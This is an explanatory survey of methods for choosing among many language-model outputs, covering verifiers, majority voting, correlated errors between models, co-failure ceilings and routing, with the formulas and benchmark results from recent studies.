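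With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the chosen program was correct on 85.8% of HumanEval+ problems before the change and 72.0% after it. At least one of the 64 programs was still correct on 84.0% of the problems, down from 90.5%. The tests reflected the same misunderstanding, as the share containing an input that contradicted the false sentence fell by 18.9 percentage points. Removing the sentence only from the test writer's instructions, while keeping the same programs, reduced the number of wrong choices. For errors that come from a shared misunderstanding, f can be close to 1 however many tests the model writes.

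### Choosing among ten edits

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation-verification gap as coverage minus the success rate of the answers a system selects. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system for narrowing this gap on real software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made ten attempts at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. In each attempt, it wrote an edit and a script to test it, and revised both after seeing the results of running the script.

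Selection then took three steps:

- The system ran all ten test scripts on all ten edits and kept the three edits that passed the most.
- The model wrote new tests to bring out differences between these three.
- After seeing the results, it chose one edit or wrote another test.

At least one edit was correct for 69.8% of issues. Picking an edit at random would have solved 45.8%. The selection method solved 57.4%, achieving about half of the possible gain over random picking. The whole run cost about $2,300, including only $132 for selection.

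Ehrlich and colleagues also applied the last two steps to a pool of five edits per issue, one from CodeMonkeys and one from each of the top four systems on the public ranking. Coverage rose to 80.8%, and the selected edits solved 66.2% of issues, compared with 62.8% for the best system alone. The method closed only about a quarter of the gap between random choice and coverage.

### Pooling weak verifiers

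Many tasks have no tests to run, and the available verifiers are reward models and language models acting as judges, which often accept wrong answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues propose Weaver, a method that combines up to 33 of these verifiers. A plain average works poorly because some verifiers are much worse than others. Weighting them by accuracy would normally require thousands of answers already marked right or wrong.

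Weaver estimates the accuracies mostly from how often the verifiers agree. It first turns each score into accept or reject and discards the least useful verifiers. Let π be the share of answers that are correct, which it estimates from about 1% of the questions. Let a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities that two verifiers accept a correct answer, and b₁ and b₂ the probabilities that they accept a wrong one. If their errors are independent, both accept an answer with probability

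π·a₁·a₂ + (1 − π)·b₁·b₂

Weaver doesn't need to know the right answers to measure how often both verifiers accept. Each pair of verifiers gives equations like this, and Weaver looks for the values of a and b that best fit them all. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct and selects the most likely one.

The test used 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, on one mathematics benchmark and three multiple-choice benchmarks. On average, the first answer was right 68.4% of the time, the most common answer 72.2%, and Weaver's choice 87.7%, while coverage was 91.9%. One attempt by OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model trained to reason at length, scored 86.7%. The weaker model therefore matched a stronger one without perfect tests, but on the multiple-choice questions much of the ability to identify correct answers came from the verifiers. Running the verifiers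 also takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to imitate their combined score. It kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%.

The independence assumption is doubtful. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote among judges then lowers the ceiling if it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right answers. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Weaver also had trouble on very hard problems, where few of the 100 answers were correct.

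### How far the gap had closed by late 2026

Training a verifier for one kind of task can help a great deal. *SWE-World* (2026) trained a model to predict the test report for an edit without running the tests. Using this model to choose among eight attempts raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two earlier verifiers reached about 59.5% on the same task. General-purpose models are less reliable at judging their own work. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found in four domains that taking more samples produced more correct solutions, but the models often failed to pick them out.

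In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) improved selection without any training. A judge that gives marks out of five often gives two attempts the same mark. They instead averaged the marks on a 20-step scale, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, which almost never produces a tie. They repeated this for several criteria and compared the attempts in pairs. Their tests included Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long command-line tasks.

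The last column of the table gives the share of the difference between one attempt and full coverage that selection recovered.

| Source | Benchmark | Attempts | One attempt | Selected | At least one correct | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% | 48% |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Average of four | 100 | 68.4% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 82% |
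| Kwok and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Kwok and colleagues | Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between the score from selected attempts and the score possible with perfect selection fell from 12.4 points in 2025 to 6.2 in 2026. Most of the drop seems to come from better single attempts, since selection recovered a smaller share of the possible gain in 2026. The comparison is rough because the 2026 pool had only three attempts, each from a different model. The best of those models scored 76.8% alone, and selection added 1.4 points.

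Judges that only read a record of the work can miss errors in the result. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) uses agents that inspect the finished files and run their own checks. One agent lists the requirements from the task description without seeing the attempt, so the attempt can't influence what counts as success. Other agents design, run and review the checks, and a fixed program combines the results. A check that fails to run never counts as a pass.

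They tried this on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five attempts at each. On 36 of the tasks, some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, so the choice of attempt mattered. The new method got 30 of these right, while Kwok and colleagues' method got 24 with the same underlying model. Across all 89 tasks, the new method solved 80 out of a possible 86, since no attempt had succeeded on the other three. The count is somewhat generous because a task counted as solved if a successful attempt was among those tied for first place.

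The same checks can give an agent feedback on its mistakes while it is still working. This raised the number of tasks one agent solved from 63 to 73 of 87 on Terminal-Bench and from 37 to 45 of 50 in computer security, but made the work about ten times slower.

The checks also exposed a false positive in the benchmark. One task asks for a fast program to find the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and its eigenvector. A submitted program passed the official correctness tests, which used a single random matrix of each size. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found a matrix with entries of very different magnitudes for which the program gave a wrong answer.

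## Voting and averaging among copies of one small model

Researchers often call plurality voting among one model's answers self-consistency. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model write out its reasoning before each answer, sampled 40 solutions per question and kept the most common final answer. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 56.5% with a single answer to 74.4%. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistakes lead to many different answers. In one question, a cyclist on a 60-mile ride stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. Its single answer was 40, which wrongly includes the last 15 miles, but sampled solutions reached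 the correct answer of 25 in two different ways.

*More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counted each independent answer as an agent and put up to 40 answers to a vote. Meta's Llama2-13B scored 35% on GSM8K with one answer and 59% with 40 votes, compared with 54% for one answer from Llama2-70B. This comparison favors the small model, because computation per answer is roughly proportional to model size, so its 40 answers took about seven times as much computation as the large model's one. With 40 votes, the large model scored 74%. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found that extra votes can also lower accuracy. GPT-3.5 chose the right answer to one fact-checking question 67% of the time, so more votes made that answer more certain to win. On another question, it chose the right answer 34% of the time and one particular wrong answer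 56% of the time, and with enough votes the wrong answer always won.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Take a question with two options that a model gets right with probability p, and suppose that 2m − 1 attempts have voted. Two more votes change the result only if one option leads by a single vote and both new votes go to the other. The chance that the right answer comes from behind in this way, minus the chance that it loses its lead, is

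C(2m − 1, m) · (p(1 − p))^m · (2p − 1)

This is the change in accuracy from the two extra votes. It is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below one half. As more votes are added, it shrinks faster the further p is from one half, because p(1 − p) is smaller.

Suppose that p is 0.85 on half of the questions and 0.4 on the other half, two values that Chen and colleagues used in a simulation. A single vote is right 62.5% of the time, and three votes are right 64.6% of the time. Three votes already get 94% of the easier questions right, so more votes can add little there, while accuracy on the harder questions keeps falling as votes are added. Eleven votes are right 62.2% of the time, slightly less often than a single vote, and overall accuracy eventually approaches 50%. With values of 0.65 and 0.1, overall accuracy falls first and then rises.

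### The experiment with thirty copies

In September 2026, Fortuna and Bertalanič tested voting and averaging with 13 open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters, in groups of up to 30 copies of one model. They used five question-answering benchmarks:

- GSM8K
- GSM-Hard, which has GSM8K problems with larger numbers
- MATH-500
- MMLU-Hard, a difficult part of a broad knowledge test
- ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles

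They also used 529 Fermi problems from the RealFP collection. A Fermi problem asks for a rough estimate of a quantity, such as the length of a line of all Australians holding hands.

Their analysis uses two task types from the psychologist Ivan Steiner's 1972 classification of group work. In a disjunctive task, one member's right answer is enough if the group recognises it. In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' estimates and does well if their errors cancel. The task type depends on how the group combines its answers, so a Fermi problem would be disjunctive if the group could recognise its best estimate.

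### What a very large group converges to

Suppose that a model gives the correct answer to a question with probability P and its most common wrong answer with probability Q. Each attempt changes the correct answer's lead over this rival by +1, −1 or 0, and by P − Q on average. After N attempts the expected lead is N(P − Q), while the random variation around it grows only as √N. If P is larger than Q, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities, limits the chance that this rival ties or wins to

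e^(−N(P − Q)²/2)

As more copies vote, the model's most common answer to a question becomes almost certain to win, even if it is wrong. Accuracy therefore converges to the share of questions on which the most common answer is correct.

The possible gain from voting depends on how much p, the chance that one attempt is right, differs between questions. Let p̄ be its average, and define

ρ = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

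This is 0 if every question is equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong. With two options, an unlimited vote moves p to whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer. The change is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is never more than 2p(1 − p). Averaging over the questions gives

gain from voting ≤ 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ)

In the experiment, ρ averaged 0.78. A model with that ρ and 34% accuracy can gain at most ten percentage points from voting, even with infinitely many votes. The actual gain is usually much smaller, because voting lowers accuracy on some questions while raising it on others.

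The same ρ gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the actual ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the copies' errors have correlation ρ, their votes are never worth more than 1/ρ independent voters, however many copies vote. At ρ = 0.78, thirty copies carry as much information as 1.3 independent voters. The copies do not influence one another, but their errors are correlated because the same questions are hard for all of them.

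For Fermi problems, Fortuna and Bertalanič measured error in powers of ten, as log₁₀(estimate/truth), so an estimate that is ten times too high has an error of 1. Averaging these errors is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the estimates. On question k, each copy's error is a bias b_k, which all copies of the model share, plus a random part with variance σ_k². The mean squared error of a group's average is

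mean of b_k² + (mean of σ_k²)/N

As with Galton's ox, averaging shrinks only the second term. But the bias here can be positive on one question and negative on the next, so a model's errors can cancel out across a benchmark even when averaging its answers to each question gains almost nothing. The errors of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B averaged −0.04 over the RealFP questions, indistinguishable from zero, yet a group of five copies reduced its typical error by only 2.2%.

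### What the groups gained

The table gives average accuracy in percent. Revision means two further rounds in which the agents saw one another's answers and could change their own. For RealFP, the groups averaged their estimates instead of voting, and an estimate counts as right if it is within a factor of ten of the true value.

| Benchmark | One agent | Thirty agents combined | At least one of thirty right | Two agents after revision | Thirty agents after revision |
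|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.3 | 34.3 | 54.4 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 18.0 | 19.1 | 28.9 | 32.2 | 33.1 |
| MATH-500 | 29.7 | 32.1 | 47.1 | 39.0 | 39.1 |
| MMLU-Hard | 52.4 | 52.9 | 67.7 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.1 | 83.7 | 88.4 | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| RealFP | 31.6 | 33.4 | 57.3 | 30.6 | 34.0 |

On GSM8K, thirty agents produced at least one right answer far more often than one agent did, but voting did not raise accuracy. To check the theory, Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated how often each model gave each answer and used these frequencies to predict voting accuracy at every group size. Across 650 combinations of model, benchmark and size, the predictions were off by 0.48 points on average. Voting failed because the most common answer was wrong, so more votes would not have helped.

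More varied answers did not help voting much either. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the average number of different answers among thirty attempts from 3.3 to 13. Coverage rose from 13.5% to 22.8%, but voting accuracy rose only from 10% to 11%, because most of the additional answers were wrong.

On the Fermi problems, the shared bias was typically about two powers of ten (a factor of 100), while the random error was about 0.75 powers of ten. The bias accounted for about 87% of the squared error, so averaging any number of copies could have removed only about 13%. Averaging thirty copies reduced the average absolute error from 1.84 to 1.71 powers of ten, or from a factor of about 69 to about 51. Averaging across different models removes somewhat more error, because their biases only partly overlap.

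Some of this apparent bias comes from errors in the answer key. For example, RealFP gives the number of a person's ancestors as 2 × 10^90, and such an error affects the calculation in the same way as a bias shared by every copy. Bias still made up 82% of the squared error after excluding the 144 questions where the models' median estimate differed from the reference by more than a factor of 1,000. That figure is conservative because the filter also removes questions where the key was right and the models were badly wrong.

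A November follow-up, Fortuna and Bertalanič's *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), extended the test to 15 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Using groups of thirty copies instead of a single agent reduced error by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. The reduction would have been 74 to 79% if the estimates had scattered around the true value instead of a wrong one. The random parts of the copies' errors were practically uncorrelated, so the copies did behave as independent attempts.

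All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching from one to the other at about two million. This common tendency explained only about 17% of the shared error, and a correction fitted on other questions left that error almost unchanged. The one large gain was on 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, where averaging reduced the error of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by 21.7%. Answers to those questions varied more from attempt to attempt, and the formula predicts a gain under that condition.

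### Did the agents learn from one another?

Revision improved accuracy on arithmetic much more than voting did. It raised GSM8K accuracy by 26.5 points when each agent had one peer and by 26.6 points when each had 29. This suggests that the agents were not learning from their peers, since 29 peers should have offered more to learn from than one.

Most of the gain cannot have come from agents copying a right final answer. In groups of two, at least one agent was right at the start on 37.8% of the GSM8K questions, but the pair's answer after revision was right on 60.5%. So on at least 22.7% of the questions, the pair reached the right answer even though neither agent started with it.

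The likely explanation is the prompt, which had instructions to solve the problem step by step but to write the final answer first and at most four lines of reasoning afterwards. Each agent therefore answered before doing any working. Fortuna and Bertalanič chose this format to study the model's immediate answers and to avoid losing answers when a long solution ran out of space. In the revision rounds, each agent could see some working before it answered for the first time.

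In one GSM8K question, a house would cool to 12 degrees at night, each log burned adds 5 degrees, and the pipes freeze below 32. Two copies of Llama-3.1-8B each answered six logs. The first gave its answer before working out, in its explanation, that adding 20 degrees takes four logs. The second made a mistake in its reasoning. Both answered four in the next round, the first by following its own working and the second by adopting its peer's. Peers can therefore help, but the first agent could have corrected its answer just by checking its own work.

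Two other results suggest that the missing reasoning is a large part of the explanation. A single agent with five times as many tokens gained 12.4 points on GSM8K, nearly half the gain from revision. Two of the 13 models, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, reason before answering regardless of the prompt. Groups of five copies of these models gained only 3.2 and 6.7 points by the end of revision, averaged over the five benchmarks, while groups of Microsoft's phi-4 gained 20.9.

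The September experiment did not settle the matter because it had no agents that revised alone. The November follow-up added them, though only for estimation problems. On RealFP, revision without peers reduced the groups' error by 0.029 powers of ten, and revision with peers reduced it by 0.021. Both gains are tiny, and the difference between them is within the margin of error. Peers did clearly reduce disagreement. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let groups of five exchange answers, the spread of the estimates fell by 93%, while their shared bias stayed the same.

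Agreement can even replace a good estimate with a bad one. When five copies of Qwen2.5-7B were asked about the line of Australians, four answered between 2,500 and 4,000 kilometres and the fifth answered 25,000. The reference answer is 45,700. After seeing the other answers, the fifth copy divided its own result by ten to match them, although it had been instructed that consensus was not the goal.

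Larger groups also did slightly worse after revision on some benchmarks. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by one point between groups of five and groups of thirty, possibly because several peers with the same wrong intermediate result draw the others towards it. An earlier study, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), estimated that however many copies of Qwen2.5-7B debate, together they carry less information than two independent agents. On GSM-Hard, the limit was about 1.8 independent agents. According to the study's fitted formula, thirty copies that did not influence one another would be worth about five or six independent agents.

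### Voting when the model reasons first

The size of these results may not carry over to ordinary use, because the starting accuracy was low. The 34% on GSM8K is an average over models that mostly answered without working through the problems. The older Llama-3-8B-Instruct did much better on GSM8K in the 2024 experiment with thousands of attempts.

The answer-first format probably also reduced the gain from voting. Reasoning gives a model more opportunities to vary, and Wang and colleagues had found that voting helped less when the reasoning was short. In their tests, 40 votes raised the GSM8K accuracy of LaMDA-137B, another Google model, from 17.1% to 27.7% when it reasoned in full sentences, but only from 5.0% to 6.5% when it wrote bare equations. In the September experiment, thirty votes added 7.2 and 2.8 points for the two models that reason first, and changed the others' scores by between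 −1.0 and +1.0 points. Some of that advantage may have arisen because R1-Distill-Qwen-14B often ran out of tokens before finishing, and thirty attempts make it more likely that some finish.

The Fermi results have the same weakness. In the Australian example, four of the five copies reported about a tenth of what their own working gave, so part of their shared bias came from answering before working through the estimate. The follow-up also asked for answers first and turned off the models' extended reasoning, so it doesn't show how much of the bias would remain if the models could calculate first.

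However, reasoning does not remove the limit on voting. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared 74,944 answers from the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. This works against the original hypothesis of self-consistency, which relies on mistakes being scattered. Giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, benchmark and model.

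Gains from voting have also shrunk as models have improved. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that with recent models, these gains level off after a few samples, and accuracy sometimes declines with many. On easy questions, the first answer is usually already right. On very hard ones, the most common answer is often wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that when small models answered difficult science questions, a vote over 64 reasoned answers was less accurate than a single answer on most of the questions.

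Even so, voting may have lowered the average score only slightly, since a model that is right 5% of the time on a problem can lose at most five percentage points there. In practice, it is hard to know when to vote. The study tested two signals that take little computation, the level of agreement among a few answers and the model's uncertainty about each token, and neither worked. A few answers may agree because they all repeat the model's most common mistake.

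## Pools of different models that fail on the same questions

Copies of one model gain little from voting because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Models from different companies could do better if differences in training data and methods led them to make different mistakes.

### Shared mistakes across 350 models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It considered only these questions because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right. The data covered 349 models answering 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard.

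When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

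Two models from the same developer agreed more often than two from different developers, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM, perhaps because a company reuses data and components. Accuracy was also related to agreement after accounting for shared developers. On HELM, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models.

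It is less clear why accurate models agree more when they are wrong. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options are closer to the truth, and better models may prefer those. Weak models probably also guess more, which scatters their answers. Faulty answer keys could also be a cause, because every model that gives the right answer is then counted as making the same mistake. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image-recognition benchmarks and found that 42 to 48% of the five most accurate models' apparent errors were on images flagged as mislabelled. On the Fermi problems in the previous section, though, faulty keys explained only a small part of the shared error.

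Shared judgements can matter even when models' answers aren't combined by vote. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms' rankings were independent, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been poor candidates.

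### How many independent votes a pool is worth

The effective number of votes, which the previous section used for copies, also applies to different models. Suppose that N votes each have variance σ² and that every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N, while the average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. *Odds Law* (2026) sets the two equal to derive the formula used there:

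n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

If the correlation between voters' errors is r = 0.5, thirty voters are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding more voters can never raise that number above 1/r, or two. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's November experiment with Fermi problems, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for copies of one model. Thirty different models would therefore be equivalent to 1.65 independent estimates, and thirty copies of one model to 1.10.

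The formula describes how much the vote share fluctuates, not how often the majority is right. If every voter is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 60% of the time on the other half, r is 0.12, and the vote share of even a huge pool fluctuates about as much as that of eight independent voters. The huge pool's majority would still almost always be right, because each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. Correlation limits the majority's accuracy when it arises from questions that most voters get wrong.

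Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found many such questions. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 sentence pairs, and the correct label for each was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth

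9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On three other sets of judgements, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

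Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges had been independent. Some of these errors are debatable, because people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

Choosing judges from different developers did not help. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from two developers, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A smaller panel of the best judge from each developer was worth only 1.93 votes. Asking the nine judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike. Giving more weight to the more reliable judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

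Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that accepted or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. They assumed each model has a hidden score on each item and makes a mistake when the score crosses a threshold. The correlation ρ between two models' hidden scores is usually higher than the correlation between their errors. For repeated votes by one model, the median ρ was 1.00. For open models from different families, the average ρ was about 0.6.

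If every voter is right with probability p and all pairs have the same ρ, the majority's error rate falls towards a limit above zero as voters are added:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, an unlimited number of voters reduces the error rate from 20% to 14%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that, under the same assumptions, no other way of combining the votes can get below this limit.

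### The co-failure ceiling

If every model in a pool gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right. The co-failure rate, β, is the share of questions on which this happens. Any method that returns one member's answer therefore has an accuracy of at most

1 − β

This limit applies to votes, to routers, which choose a model for each question, and to cascades, which try a cheap model first and then a stronger one if the cheap model's confidence seems low. None of them can beat the best single member by more than the share of questions that member gets wrong, minus β.

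Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem, using 330 problems from MATH-500. The models ranged from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. The best model solved 83.6% of the problems, and 94.8% were solved by at least one model, so perfect selection among the models' answers could have added 11.2 points. Every model was wrong on the remaining 17 problems, a co-failure rate of 5.2%.

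Seventeen is a small number of problems, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. The rate also depends on which models are in the pool and how many attempts each one makes. Chen left out "thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering, and 83.6% is a low score for the best model in a 2026 pool. The strongest current systems may have a lower co-failure rate, and giving each model several attempts could reduce it further.

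A developer can use the same measurement to estimate how much a router could help before building one. Even at the lower end of the interval, 3.0%, a router could score at most 97.0%. If the best model already scored 96%, for example, a router could add at most about one point, which might not justify the cost of running it.

### Why pairwise correlation cannot reveal the rate

Developers often use the average correlation between pairs of models to decide whether a pool is diverse enough. Chen uses a three-model example to show that pools with the same pairwise correlations can have different co-failure rates. The table gives the share of questions in each category.

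| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 25% | 0% |
| Exactly one wrong | 0% | 75% |
| Exactly two wrong | 75% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 0% | 25% |
| Majority right | 25% | 75% |
| At least one right | 100% | 75% |

Suppose the errors are spread evenly over the three models. In both pools, each model is then wrong on half of the questions, and any two are wrong together on a quarter of them, as they would be if their errors were independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But a perfect router would be right on every question in pool A and on only three-quarters in pool B, while a majority vote would do much better in pool B.

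Joint failures matter more as a pool grows. Suppose that all models fail on the same 5% of questions, and that each is independently wrong 20% of the time on the rest. Two models are both wrong on 8.8% of all questions, and ten models are all wrong on 5.0%. Adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%. A statistical model of hidden scores like Li and Hai's, fitted to how often pairs fail together, would predict that the rate keeps falling towards zero.

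Chen tried such a prediction on the MATH-500 results. The predicted co-failure rate was 2.1% with one average correlation for all models and 2.3% with a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs, both less than half of the measured 5.2%. The predicted and measured rates matched for random pairs of models, but the gap between them widened steadily as Chen added models.

An earlier version of Chen's analysis overstated the gap because it used the ordinary correlation between errors instead of the correlation between hidden scores. The resulting prediction of 0.16% made the measured rate look 32 times too high.

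Turkmen and colleagues found that a hidden-score model fit the joint errors of 12 AI models on medical questions well. The two results are compatible because Turkmen and colleagues tested far fewer models, on questions with only two possible answers.

### Multiple choice can hide joint failure

Chen found that the co-failure rate depended strongly on whether models had to produce an answer or choose one. The table's second row covers difficult programming-contest problems, and Chen ran each program on many test inputs. GPQA-Diamond is a subset of the GPQA science questions.

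| Questions | Models | All models wrong | Co-failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

The free-response questions were the multiple-choice questions without the options. Five language models graded the answers by majority vote. The co-failure rate was 3.8% if one judge's approval was enough and 24.1% if approval had to be unanimous, so its exact value is uncertain, but it was above zero under every rule.

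Guessing explains much of the difference between the formats. With four options, the chance that 52 random guessers all miss the right answer is less than one in a million.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models on 305 four-option questions. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5% of them, and a vote by all fifteen was right on 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the group collectively knows the answers but that voting cannot recover them. The figure is not evidence of collective knowledge, because at least one of fifteen random guessers would be right on about 98.7% of four-option questions.

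Voting scored almost ten points above the average model's 74.6% and six points below the best model, so it was a good choice for a user who did not know which model was best. It could not do better because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Models can all miss a question for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Of the five questions that every model missed, one depended on an administrative resolution that the models had not received, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a contested legal doctrine.

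### Routing between models

A router tries to send each question to the model most likely to get it right. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports average scores of 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for a perfect router. Many routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

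Chen had similar results with 15 models and a mixture of easier questions. The best of four routers scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best single model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. One router, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the best single model. Chen did not train a router on MATH-500, so it is unknown how much of the 11.2 points a router could gain there.

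Routers usually choose a model from the question alone, which may give little indication of which model will fail. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 methods and found that they could learn which models were generally stronger but not which would succeed on a particular hard question. More training data and larger networks for reading the questions added only 1.24 points on average. A model's first steps towards an answer might be more informative, but the system must use compute to generate them before it can choose.

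The score of a perfect router also includes luck. If two models each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, at least one of them will be right on 75% of the questions in a single run, but a router that chooses a model in advance has an expected score of only 50%. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) corrects for this bias, which earlier estimates of the possible gain did not. A verifier that sees both answers could still select the ones that are correct by luck.

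### When a mixture beats its best member

Adding a different model to a group often means adding a worse one. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On a hard knowledge test, the vote was on average ten points less accurate than the best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

The result reversed when the models were about equally good. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from the best model. Combining three answers from different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than combining three from the best model. The mixture was ahead in all 60 random splits of the data, by 1 to 5 points. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more alike, the advantage was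 2 points and not statistically significant.

Turkmen and colleagues chose models one at a time, each time adding the one that gave the most new information about the right answer. A group of five chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3% on medical questions, compared with 17.0% for a group of the five most accurate models. Four of the most accurate models came from OpenAI and often made the same mistakes. Another method put more weight on avoiding similar models, and in one run the second model it chose was right only 66% of the time. That method's error rate never fell much below 17.3%.

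The gain is larger in software, where developers can run several versions of a program on the same input and use the most common output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it reviews, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently, and the choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt.

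Even with these gains, a mixed group may not beat the best model used repeatedly. On Fermi problems, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that groups of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the average of five groups, each made up of copies of one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a group of copies of the most accurate model.

### Answers that no member gave

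The co-failure ceiling does not apply to a system that reads the members' work and writes a new answer. For example, the system could combine the right method from one wrong solution with the correct arithmetic from another. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a model trained both to recognise a correct solution and to combine parts of several flawed ones.

Such systems do sometimes pass the ceiling. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model that read several attempts wrote a correct answer on about 1% of questions where all the attempts were wrong. To credit this to combining the attempts, we need to know how often the model would have succeeded without seeing them.

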